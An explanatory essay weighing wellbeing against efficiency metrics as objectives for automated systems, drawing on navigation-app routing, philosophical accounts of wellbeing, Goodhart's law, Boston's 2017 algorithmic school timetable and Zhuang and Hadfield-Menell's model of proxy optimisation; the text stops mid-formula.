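# Wellbeing and quality of life as objectives for intelligent systems, compared with efficiency metrics

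## Wellbeing, efficiency and objectives: the basic ideas

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what it consists of, and economists and psychologists have later joined the debate. The dispute matters in practice when people hand decisions to automated systems, because such a system optimizes the quantity its designers chose, and designers tend to choose what they can easily count, such as cost, speed or clicks. Quality of life is a slightly wider term that also covers the conditions that support wellbeing, such as health, time, safety and relationships. A system can do its job efficiently and lower somebody's quality of life as a result. Whether that loss should be weighed against the savings or left out of the calculation depends on what one means by efficiency and what one takes wellbeing to be.

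### A route planner and a row of bedrooms

Consider a route planner, the software that gives drivers directions. One evening it finds that a residential street shortens a trip across town from twenty minutes to eighteen. Six hundred drivers follow the new directions, and the street, which has bedrooms along its whole length, fills with traffic until midnight. (The figures are invented.)

The *objective* of a system is the quantity that its designers build or train it to increase or reduce, which here is travel time. An *objective function* expresses this mathematically by assigning a number to every possible outcome, and the software searches for the outcome with the best number. Travel time is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Nearly all drivers want a shorter journey only because they want to be home. The noise in the bedrooms is an *externality*,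 a harm or benefit that falls on people whose interests the decision-maker does not count. The residents are not using the app, so nothing that happens to them changes the number. An *efficiency metric* divides a counted output by a counted input. By cutting each trip from twenty minutes to eighteen, the planner has raised the number of trips per hour of driving from three to three and a third, an efficiency gain of 11 per cent.

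Real planners work much like this one. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) described apps that typically minimise each driver's own travel time, without considering how much traffic a residential street can absorb. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a research centre on smart cities at Berkeley and wrote about the problem in 2019, later told Communications of the ACM that she knew of no fix within the routing systems. The evidence on the overall effect is mixed. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) lists findings from earlier research that include savings in travel time, fuel and emissions, but also extra traffic and pollution in some areas and highway traffic diverted onto city streets. It adds that robust studies of the overall effect are lacking. Choosing routes by a different criterion would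 still leave the question of how they affect residents. Researchers and mapping companies were already interested in simple, safe or beautiful routes when Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017) examined the externalities of routing in *Beautiful…but at What Cost?*, but a beautiful route also takes traffic past people's homes.

### What an efficiency figure leaves open

The 11 per cent figure is correct but incomplete. Six hundred drivers save two minutes each, or twenty hours an evening, which helps people such as a nurse coming off a shift or a father who gets home before his children are asleep. But if thirty residents each lose half an hour of sleep, they lose fifteen hours in all. The town is then five hours ahead if an hour of sleep counts the same as an hour in a car, but ten hours behind if it counts double. Somebody has to choose the outputs, inputs, people and weights before computing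 the ratio, and the ratio alone does not show what they chose.

In practice, the choice tends to favour whatever is easiest to measure. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued that efficiency inevitably comes to mean measurable efficiency. In *A Note on that Dirty Word “Efficiency”*, Mintzberg (1982) pointed out that costs are usually easier to measure than benefits, so a drive for efficiency often shrinks to a drive for economy. Economic costs are also easier to measure than social ones, so social costs rise while organisations treat them as externalities. Economic benefits crowd out social benefits in the same way. Mintzberg later added, more bluntly, that a scorecard with many kinds of criteria does not solve the problem, because it still favours the criteria that are easiest to measure. "Inevitably" is too strong, since some social costs and benefits can be measured. A hospital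 can count infections, and a city can put a noise meter in a street. But it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that what goes uncounted is rarely a random sample of what matters.

### Winners, losers and compensation

Economists also use "efficiency" in a stricter sense that refers directly to people. An arrangement is *Pareto efficient*, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, when no one can gain without someone else losing. A change that benefits at least one person and harms nobody is a Pareto improvement, and such a change is hard to object to.

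Few real changes are Pareto improvements. Sending the cars down the residential street is not one, because the residents lose, and once the cars are there, sending them back is not one either, because the drivers lose. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) explains this limit in *The Standard of Living*. The criterion rests on what he calls dominance: one situation is better than another if it has more of some valued thing and no less of any other. When each situation has more of something, dominance cannot rank them, and ranking them requires deciding how much each thing matters. Sen accepts dominance reasoning but objects to the list of valued things that economists usually apply it to, which contains only individual utilities.

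*Kaldor-Hicks efficiency*, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is a looser test that can be applied to almost any proposal. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose each driver would pay 20 pence for the two minutes, a total of £120, and each of the thirty residents would accept £3 for a disturbed night, a total of £90. The rerouting passes because the gains exceed the losses by £30. If the drivers hand over the £90, it becomes a Pareto improvement, but it passes even if the residents receive nothing. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner objected in 1999 that hypothetical compensation is not real compensation, and that the test therefore lacks the feature that made Pareto's attractive. A common defence is that gains and losses even out over many decisions,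 but this is true only if the same people do not keep losing.

There is reason to fear that they would. A household short of cash will accept less money for the same bad night. Residents of a rich street might ask for £5 a head, or £150 in total, and the rerouting would fail the test. If residents of a poor street asked for only £1.50 a head, as they might, it would pass easily. A planner built on this test would steer traffic towards poor streets, even though the people there sleep no better through engine noise than anyone else.

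Both tests rely on the words "better off" and "worse off" without explaining them. For that one needs an account of wellbeing.

### Four accounts of wellbeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is non-instrumentally good for a person. Pleasure or friendship might qualify, but money does not, because it helps only through what it buys. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* treats this classification as standard, though it argues for a broader one. Sen's capability approach developed alongside these theories, from a dispute about equality.

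Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham judged experiences chiefly by their duration and intensity, so the view seems easy to quantify. Its best support is the idea that nothing can benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The most famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user, for life, whatever experiences he found most enjoyable or valuable, such as writing a great novel. He would never know that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, and if he was right, something besides experience matters.

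Hedonists can reply that people who value novels and friendships for their own sake may get more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly, so the intuition against the machine could be useful but mistaken. The intuition may also come partly from liking the life one already has. The encyclopedia's entry seems right to warn against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at this one thought experiment. A designer who accepted hedonism would have the system measure feelings, perhaps by asking the residents each morning how the night had been. As with the machine, only feelings would count, so if sleeping pills left the residents as content as a quiet street would, the system would have no reason to prefer the quiet street.

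On a desire theory, or preference theory as economists usually call it, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This handles the experience machine, because the user wanted to write a novel and has not written one. It also allows for differences between people. One tenant hates the traffic, while another barely hears it and loves the low rent. The theory became dominant, though, because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices. A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices show her to prefer, as distinct from what she says or what is good for her. A system built on this account would track which routes drivers accept and what buyers pay for houses on quiet streets.

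People can get what they want and be no better off. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, an addict with a free and endless supply is doing very well. One repair is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, but an orphan who has known only a monastery may choose to remain a monk because he has no idea what a gardener's life would be like. Another is to count only the desires that a fully informed person would have, but John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her. Even so, every repair takes the theory further from the choices people actually make, and those choices were its practical attraction.

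Sen makes the more basic objection that inferring wellbeing from people's choices confuses choosing with benefiting. A man may act for the glory of his football team or the benefit of his great-aunt, and his own wellbeing may have little to do with his choice.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. The psychologist Martin Seligman has proposed positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. One argument for the view is that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, and it would be odd to say that their wanting to makes it worth doing. The usual objection is that the view is elitist, because whoever draws up the list may tell contented people that their lives are lacking. Some philosophers respond with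 a hybrid view, on which an item benefits a person only if she also enjoys it or wants it. Others put autonomy on the list, or point out that a view about what is good for people does not entitle anyone to impose it.

That last answer is less reassuring when the list becomes a system's objective, because the system will act on it, while a philosopher can hold the same list without interfering in anyone's life. The account gives designers definite things to measure, such as hours of sleep, air quality, or how often neighbours see one another, but much less help in deciding how to weigh them against each other. T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that personal relations and success in one's rational aims are both part of a good life, doubts that any theory will ever settle how such goods compare, because so much depends on context.

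The capability approach starts from what people are able to do and be. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagined a disabled man with a sunny temperament who has the same income as other people and is as happy as they are. Measuring his goods or his happiness would show no deprivation, even though he cannot move about as others can. Sen argued that such measures miss "basic capabilities", a person's ability to do certain basic things such as move around, meet her nutritional needs and take part in the life of the community. In later terminology, functionings are what a person actually does and is, and capabilities are her real opportunities to achieve them.

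The strongest reason for looking beyond resources is that people differ in what they can do with them. Sen describes two poor men, the richer of whom eats more but is worse nourished because he has a parasitic disease and a faster metabolism. Resources and wellbeing can also diverge for a whole class. Sen notes that measures of the British working class's material prosperity rose little between 1780 and 1820, while the death rate fell quite steadily. Between 1820 and 1840, prosperity seems to have grown a little, but the death rate stopped falling and began to rise.

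One objection to the capability approach is that it is incomplete. Its defenders describe it as a flexible framework that needs filling in, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) reports. Sen himself conceded that combining capabilities into an index is a serious problem and that the weights will vary with the culture, so the approach does not give designers a single number. Opportunities are also hard to observe. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has every legal right to vote but has no car and lives 200 kilometres from the polling station. A record of who voted would not distinguish her from a neighbour who preferred to stay at home. On the noisy street, a system would have to find out whether a child could cross to the park alone, or whether a tenant could afford to leave, and a log of journeys contains neither fact.

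### When people stop wanting what they cannot have

Sen's cheerful man illustrates a problem for any account of wellbeing that relies on what people feel or want. *Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people have reduced to match what they can get. Sen writes that the underdog copes with inequality by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* gives the example of people who are objectively very sick but may sincerely report that their health is fine. Happiness adapts too, so the objection applies to hedonists as well as preference theorists.

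If the street stays noisy for five years, the tenants may buy earplugs, stop complaining and no longer expect to sleep before midnight. Those who mind the noise most may move out, so rents would reflect the preferences of those who mind it least. A system that tracked complaints, moods or prices would then register the problem as solved, even though the noise continued.

Preference theorists can answer part of this. A tenant who has given up *desiring* quiet would probably still take it if someone offered, so she still *prefers* it, and that preference goes unsatisfied. However, nobody can observe a preference for an option that is never on offer. The political theorist Jon Elster modelled adaptation on the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Serene Khader argues that not all the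 cases people call adaptive fit his account. There is also a risk that anyone allowed to dismiss contentment as mere adaptation could overrule whomever they like. Sen does not go so far. He thinks happiness plainly counts towards how well a person is living, but rejects the idea that nothing else does.

Before any adaptation sets in, all four accounts agree that a resident of the street who lies awake is worse off. She is miserable, is not getting what she wants, is losing sleep that her health needs, and cannot rest in her own bed. We can therefore count her loss as a real loss, and the drivers' two minutes as a real gain, without settling which account is right. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* makes a similar argument on a larger scale, that people broadly agree on many of the things that make lives go well even though no theory commands a consensus.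 Five years on, however, when the resident may have adapted, measures of feeling and choice could miss her loss altogether, while a count of hours slept would still show it.

### Goodhart's law

Whichever account a designer prefers, the system will have to work from some measurement, and a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it as the target. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. For example, complaints about noise are a decent guide to noise as long as nobody is trying to reduce complaints. If the city pays the routing company for every drop in complaints, the company can send fewer cars down the street, or it can lower the count more cheaply by hiding the complaints form five screens deep.

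The problem with the bedrooms in the original example was simpler, because the objective included neither sleep nor a proxy for it. A proof set out below gives conditions under which an optimiser will sacrifice what its objective omits. Adding sleep would fix the omission but expose the new measure to Goodhart's law. The Gradient essay gives GDP and clicks as familiar examples of measures that came to shape the behaviour of the people who used them, and asks whether measures of wellbeing could avoid the same fate. Their subject does not protect them, since officials whose pay depended on residents' reported satisfaction could raise the scores by sending out the questionnaire on a sunny Sunday.

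The nine cases that follow, beginning with a school timetable in Boston, bear on whether the losses that efficient systems leave uncounted are real, and how they compare with what the savings can buy. They also bear on whether measures of wellbeing are any more reliable than cost, speed or clicks once they become targets.

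## Boston's school timetable, where a cheaper plan disrupted family life

In 2017 Boston Public Schools, which runs the city's 125 public schools, used an optimisation program to redraw its bus routes and then its whole timetable. The new routes began that autumn and saved about $5 million a year, but the timetable was dropped after sixteen days. Unlike the route planner in the earlier example, the timetable program included people's health in its objective, because officials wanted teenagers to sleep later and young children to get home before dark. The objective included little or nothing about how the new hours would affect a family's day.

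### The competition and the buses

Boston staggers its school hours because buses are expensive. One bus can then serve a school that starts at 7:30, another that starts at 8:30 and a third that starts at 9:30. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the district adopted these three slots in 1990 and meant schools to rotate through them every five years. Nobody enforced the rotation, and most schools still had their 1990 hours a generation later. By then the district was spending more than a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport, and more per pupil than any other district in the country. Some of that money paid for things people valued, such as a choice of schools across the city and places for children with special needs. At a budget hearing, a district official called the transport line "the equity line" (City of Boston, 2017).

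In the winter of 2016, the district launched a national competition for a better routing method, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account of the project. Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won with two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

Their algorithm begins by assigning pupils to bus stops. For each school it minimises

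number of stops + *b* × total walking distance,

where *b* is a weight that sets how much an extra stop matters against a longer walk. Each child has a list of permitted stops, and for a child who needs collecting from the door the list contains only her home. The program then joins stops into trips. It starts from a random stop and keeps adding whichever stop lengthens the trip least, until the bus is full or the ride would exceed a time limit. Many repetitions give a large stock of possible trips, from which it selects a set that covers every stop at the lowest combined cost in trips and riding time.

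The program produces several complete plans for each school by changing the weight on riding time. Some plans use few buses with long rides, and others use more buses with short ones. The program then chooses one plan per school, looking for the combination that needs the fewest buses across the city. The plan with the fewest buses for one school may keep a bus so long that it cannot reach the next school. In the team's tests on artificial districts, choosing from two plans per school instead of one cut the number of buses by 20 per cent. Finally, the program gives each bus its itinerary for the day.

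The program found a solution for Boston with 530 buses, while planners drawing routes by hand had needed 650. The district cautiously took only 50 buses off the road in the first year. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes, so by that measure, at least, the saving did not make children worse off.

### Choosing the start times

School start times determine which trips one bus can make in sequence, so the team expected further savings from changing them. Sleep Review reported that the new timetable would allow ten start times, every 15 minutes from 7:15 to 9:30. With 125 schools, that makes 10 to the power of 125 possible timetables, far too many to work out the bus routes for each.

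The team therefore built a proxy for bus costs, which scores each pair of trips by the gap *g* between the end of one and the start of the other. A pair scores 0 if a single bus could not serve both trips or if the gap exceeds some limit *T*. Otherwise it scores −(1 − *g*/*T*), which rises from −1 when the second trip can start at once to 0 when the gap reaches the limit. With a limit of 30 minutes, a ten-minute gap scores −2/3. The sum of these scores over all the trips of two schools measures how well any two opening times fit together, and a further term keeps the times from bunching.

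Other aims enter as penalties on giving a school a certain time, or on giving two schools a certain pair of times. The program then minimises a weighted sum,

*w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*C*ₙ,

in which each *C* is the total penalty under one aim and each *w* is a weight that the district sets. It searches by picking a few schools at random, finding their best times while all the others stay fixed, and repeating this until it finds no further improvement.

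The district had drawn four main aims from its consultations: more high-school pupils starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and transport savings to spend in classrooms, with all of this shared out fairly. Another rule stopped large neighbouring high schools from letting out at the same time. The team ran tens of thousands of combinations and found that the aims for teenagers and young children conflicted very little with saving buses.

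In a survey that began in autumn 2016, parents and staff scored possible start times, at every quarter-hour between 7:00 and 9:30, from 1 to 7. The district rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0, and gave parents twice the weight of staff. On average, people preferred start times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a school. The team estimated that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Officials concluded that the average score meant little and went back to the broader aims.

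That decision removed the only term through which childcare and parents' working hours might have entered the calculation. The team's technical appendix lists, among the options it explored with the district, penalties for moving a school from its current time and for clashes with after-school programmes, so the model could include both. But neither is among the four main aims, and the optimisation cannot have penalised change very heavily if it moved 84 per cent of schools.

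A small example shows how much can hang on such a penalty. Suppose an elementary school of 300 pupils now opens at 9:30, which requires one extra bus and keeps every pupil past 4:00. Opening at 8:30 would require two extra buses, and opening at 7:15 none. The district counts 100 points for a bus and one point for each late finish, and may add some points for every minute by which the school's time moves. (All these figures are invented.)

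| Opening time | No penalty for change | 2 points a minute | 3 points a minute | 4 points a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:15 | 0 | 270 | 405 | 540 |
| 8:30 | 200 | 320 | 380 | 440 |
| 9:30 (current) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The school gets the start time with the lowest total. With no penalty, or a penalty of two points a minute, it moves to 7:15. At three points it moves to 8:30, and at four it keeps its current time. Only the penalty differs between the columns, while the facts about buses and children stay the same. Leaving out an aim amounts to choosing a weight of zero for it, which is easy to do without noticing.

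### Sixteen days in December

The School Committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017, and parents saw the list of new hours the following night. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), a Boston.com explainer, the share of secondary pupils starting after 8:00 would rise from 27 per cent to over 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33 per cent to 15 per cent. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. The median change was an hour, and some of the largest were from 9:30 to 7:15.

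Estimates of the savings varied. Officials at the public meetings spoke of saving $5 million to $10 million with the new routes and times. The later account of the project gives $12 million a year on top of the routing savings, and Bertsimas and his co-authors mention up to $18 million for classrooms.

Jovani Fox, a single parent with a five-year-old at the Lee Academy, told one of those meetings that her daughter would have to wake at 5:00 for a school day ending at 1:15, and that she would then be paying for care until 6:00 (Dorchester Reporter, 2017). After-school care at one elementary school cost $325 a month per child. At the Henderson, where about 42 per cent of pupils had special needs, the opening would move from 8:30 to 7:15, although the district had promised to favour such schools. Officials thought the earlier buses would be more reliable for those children. Parents there were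 baffled, and one asked whether anybody had thought to exclude the school.

Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, five city councillors asked the district to reconsider, and the local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) called the plan shameful. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new hours, though the new bus routes stayed. He conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" in a letter that the Dorchester Reporter printed in full in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*.

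### Why a loss that no budget records is still a cost

*Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (WGBH, 2017) reports parents' objection that earlier dismissals would shift the cost of after-school programmes to families. That objection rests on a more general argument, which is easier to assess one premise at a time.

The wellbeing approach starts from the premise that savings matter because of what they do for people. The district would probably have agreed, since it wanted to spend the money on classrooms.

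The next premise is that people also benefit from sleep, free time and calm afternoons with their children. This is consistent with all four accounts of wellbeing described earlier.

Third, the plan would have taken some of these things from some families. This premise is the most open to doubt, because the timetable never took effect and the parents were predicting. Maggie Mancuso, who had three children at the Henderson, was glad that they would be home earlier and expected other families to adjust. But some of the loss follows from the start times alone. A child due at school by 7:15 has to get up earlier than one due at 9:30, and either goes to bed earlier or sleeps less.

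The last premise is that whether a loss appears in a budget depends on who bears it and does not affect its size. If the district had provided free care every afternoon, the cost would have appeared in its accounts. When a mother pays for the same care, the cost appears in hers. If a grandmother gives up her afternoons to provide it, nobody records the loss, though the child needs just as much care.

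Anyone who counts the district's saving therefore has to count the families' losses as well. The plan may still have been a good one, because those losses might have been smaller than the gains.

### A break-even sum

The plan loses more than it saves if the average net burden on a pupil's household is worth more than about $2 per school day. This threshold assumes a saving of $20 million a year, a little above the highest estimate, and 55,000 pupils, slightly fewer than the 56,000 in Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*. The saving is then about $364 a pupil each year, spread over 180 school days. If the plan saves $12 million, the break-even point falls to about $218 a year, or $1.21 a day.

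Two dollars a day is a net figure averaged over every pupil, including those whose hours would barely change, so it amounts to more than it may seem to beside a five o'clock alarm. A parent who is out from 8:00 until 6:00 needs four hours of care around a school day from 9:30 to 3:30. With a day from 7:15 to 1:15, she needs two and a quarter more hours in the afternoon but none in the morning, a net increase of 45 minutes. Assuming care costs $10 an hour, she pays $1,350 more a year. If about 14,800 children, 27 per cent of all pupils, were in this position, the extra care would use up the whole $20 million, even without counting lost sleep. The total for Boston could have been above or below that amount.

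The sum also leaves out the benefit of later starts for teenagers, which was a main purpose of the plan. Bertsimas and his co-authors cite research linking early starts to depression, obesity, traffic accidents and poorer results at school. If 10,000 teenagers each gained the equivalent of $500 a year (again an invented figure), that would add $5 million to the plan's benefits and raise the break-even burden to about $455 a pupil. Any harm to teenagers from later starts would have to be subtracted from that gain. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* supported later high-school starts but called on the district to limit the disruption to pupils' jobs and to the care they give younger siblings.

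The calculation is in effect a Kaldor-Hicks test and, like that test, doesn't account for who loses. The Boston.com explainer quotes a parent who put after-school care for two children at more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. The same bill would burden a lawyer's family far less. The calculation also needs a dollar value for an hour of lost sleep. The British government attempts this kind of pricing with the WELLBY.

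### Savings, habit and an unequal starting point

Defenders of the plan had a good argument that money saved on buses can pay for schooling, which also improves lives. When Chicago staggered its school hours in 2015, it had a $1.1 billion hole in its budget, and the district said that every dollar saved on buses was one it need not cut from classrooms (Education Week, 2015). If a Boston teacher cost $100,000 a year with benefits, $12 million would pay for 120 teachers, nearly one for each school. The argument about unrecorded losses has to count this benefit, since it too assumes that the purpose of money is to improve lives. But the losses to families still have to be weighed against the benefit. The district could also have used the savings to offset some of those losses. At $325 a month for ten months, $12 million would buy about 3,700 after-school places, which would have made some of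 the hypothetical compensation real.

A broader reply is that if cities refused every efficient change that hurt somebody, they would forgo many small gains that together make nearly everyone better off. A gain of 1 per cent a year compounds to 64 per cent over fifty years. These gains matter, and a family that loses from a timetable may well gain from the next improvement in hospitals or trains. Still, the saving from a new timetable is mostly a one-time cut in the number of buses, which does not compound, and a family with a five-year-old is worse off now. As with the noisy street, the same people may also keep losing, in this case parents with fixed shifts and no money for childcare. Nor does efficiency always do such harm, since Boston's own routing reform removed 50 buses without lengthening the average ride.

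Some of the anger may have come from attachment to the existing schedule. Parents protested against moves from 9:30 to 7:15, but parents and teachers at the Mildred Avenue school also protested against a move from 7:30 to 9:30. It is hard to believe that both changes were equally harmful in themselves. However, both new start times fell outside the 8:00 to 8:30 range that people had preferred in the survey, before they knew what the new hours would be. Families also choose jobs, nurses and childminders around the school day, and rearranging them takes real effort. That effort is mostly temporary, so the calculation should count it once rather than every year. A disruption valued at $1,000 per family, spread over ten years, comes to $100 a year.

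The existing timetable also harmed some pupils. Before the reform, 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, against 31 per cent of black and 27 per cent of Latino pupils, according to WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). Bertsimas and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and its average elementary start time, and poorer high-school pupils were more likely than others to start before 7:30. These pupils' losses were as unrecorded as those of the December protesters and had gone on for much longer. They continued when the plan was withdrawn, so a fair comparison must include them.

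For young children, however, the new timetable would have achieved racial equality by giving more early starts to black and Latino children as well as white ones. Just under half of the elementary pupils in each racial group would have started before 8:00. In their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, Lawyers for Civil Rights, the NAACP and a community council said that more than two-thirds of black and Latino elementary pupils would have been in the disfavoured slots before 8:00 or after 9:00. They argued that distributing changes equally is not equitable when parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with little flexibility. The law professor Ellen Goodman gives a more favourable figure in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, with about 54 per cent of pupils in every major group starting between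 8:00 and 9:00. Both figures can be right if Goodman's covers pupils of all ages, since teenagers would have gained many of the good slots that young children lost.

It is unclear how many families the protesters represented. The MIT team noticed that most critics at the committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, and Goodman adds that most of them look white in the photographs. Many high-school pupils and their parents welcomed the change online. Protesters' accounts, such as Fox's description of the 1:15 dismissal, can show what some families would lose, but not how common the loss is. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought that people would have considered the new timetable better overall if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising for. Perhaps some would have, but Ito's list of aims did not include childcare, so understanding it would not have helped a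 parent who had nobody to collect her daughter.

The district's survey, with over 10,000 responses, was a better guide than the crowd, but it had a similar weakness. Response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, and the district could not tell from the answers whether poorer households needed different hours because of their jobs.

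## A mathematical model of what an optimiser does to values its objective leaves out

Parents in Boston expected to suffer from a timetable that took little account of their working hours, but the district withdrew it before anyone could measure the harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) used a mathematical model to study when optimising an incomplete objective does more harm than good. They proved that under certain conditions the harm has no limit. Their result applies to things like sleep and family time only if those conditions hold, which later work has disputed.

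### The model

In the model, a human wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot, meaning any automated system. The state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₗ), one for each attribute the human cares about. The human's true utility, *U*(*s*), rises with each of the *L* attributes.

Because resources are limited, a state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. The cost function *C* also rises with every attribute, so once all resources are in use, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

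The human cannot write down everything that matters, so the robot's objective is a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. The robot moves the world through feasible states to bring the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value, and the human's utility influences the robot's choices only through the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to no more than 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the others at 7 (invented figures), for a total of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. If the system raises those two together and lowers the other two equally, true utility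 rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and community wellbeing reach zero. Someone who checked only the first months would see real gains and conclude that the objective was a good one.

### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose the robot has settled in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the robot cannot have settled there. Therefore, if the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor.

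The floor might be tolerable, so this does not yet prove harm. The main theorem covers any level of utility *u*, however low, and any increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute. If that attribute's floor is low enough, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to *u* or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this holds if and only if, for every *u*, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least *u* is *compact*, which here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is bad.

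Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. Compactness holds, for example, if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the cost of another unit of an attribute never approaches zero, and the utility gained from each extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero. The theorem applies to any algorithm the robot might use to maximise its proxy.

### Twelve units of speed, low cost and rest

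Suppose a workplace has twelve units of resources to divide among speed, low cost and rest for its staff, in amounts *a*, *b* and *c*. True utility is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since going from one unit to two adds as much as going from four to eight. True utility is highest, at 4.16, when each gets four units. The proxy is ln *a* + ln *b*, which leaves out rest. The last column shows true utility when square roots replace the logarithms.

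| Rest | Speed and low cost, each | Proxy (logarithms) | True utility (logarithms) | True utility (square roots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.22 | 3.91 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 5.69 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 | 5.19 |
| 0.01 | 5.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 | 5.00 |
| towards 0 | towards 6 | towards 3.58 | falls without limit | towards 4.90 |

When utility is logarithmic, the last cuts to rest lose the most true utility for each unit gained in the proxy. A robot that maximises the proxy will still cut rest from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the proxy by less than 0.02 and lowers true utility by more than two points.

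The logarithmic case satisfies the theorem exactly if one measures each attribute by its logarithm, which can take any value down to minus infinity. None of the three logarithms can exceed ln 12, about 2.48, so if they must add up to at least *u*, none can fall below *u* − 4.97. The set of values that meet this requirement is therefore compact, and without the requirement the logarithm of rest can fall without limit. With square roots, rest can fall only to zero, where true utility is still 4.90, so ignoring rest altogether loses only 1.1 points out of 6.

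The size of the harm, and how far savings can compensate for it, therefore depend on whether the omitted good is essential, meaning that nothing else can make up for losing it. If efficiency doubled the workplace's resources to twenty-four units and rest stayed at 0.1, true utility with logarithms would be 2.66, far below the original 4.16. With square roots, staff with no rest at all would have a utility of 6.93, compared with 6 under an even split of twelve units. The argument that savings can make up for the omitted good is strong for something like a pleasant lunch break and weak for sleep. A legal minimum can also limit the harm. If the law guaranteed two units of rest, the logarithmic loss with twelve units would be only a quarter of a point.

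### Two remedies

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything that its objective omits. Suppose the workplace starts with two units of speed, six of low cost and four of rest, and its true utility is the sum of their logarithms, 3.87. A robot that may not change rest can only shift resources between speed and low cost, and it reaches the best division, four units of each. With rest fixed, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. But the robot must leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do reliably.

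The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At regular intervals the human checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may be wasteful, because the robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe course would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up omitted attributes only where doing so raises the proxy.

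The human then chooses what to list according to each attribute's *sensitivity*,

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

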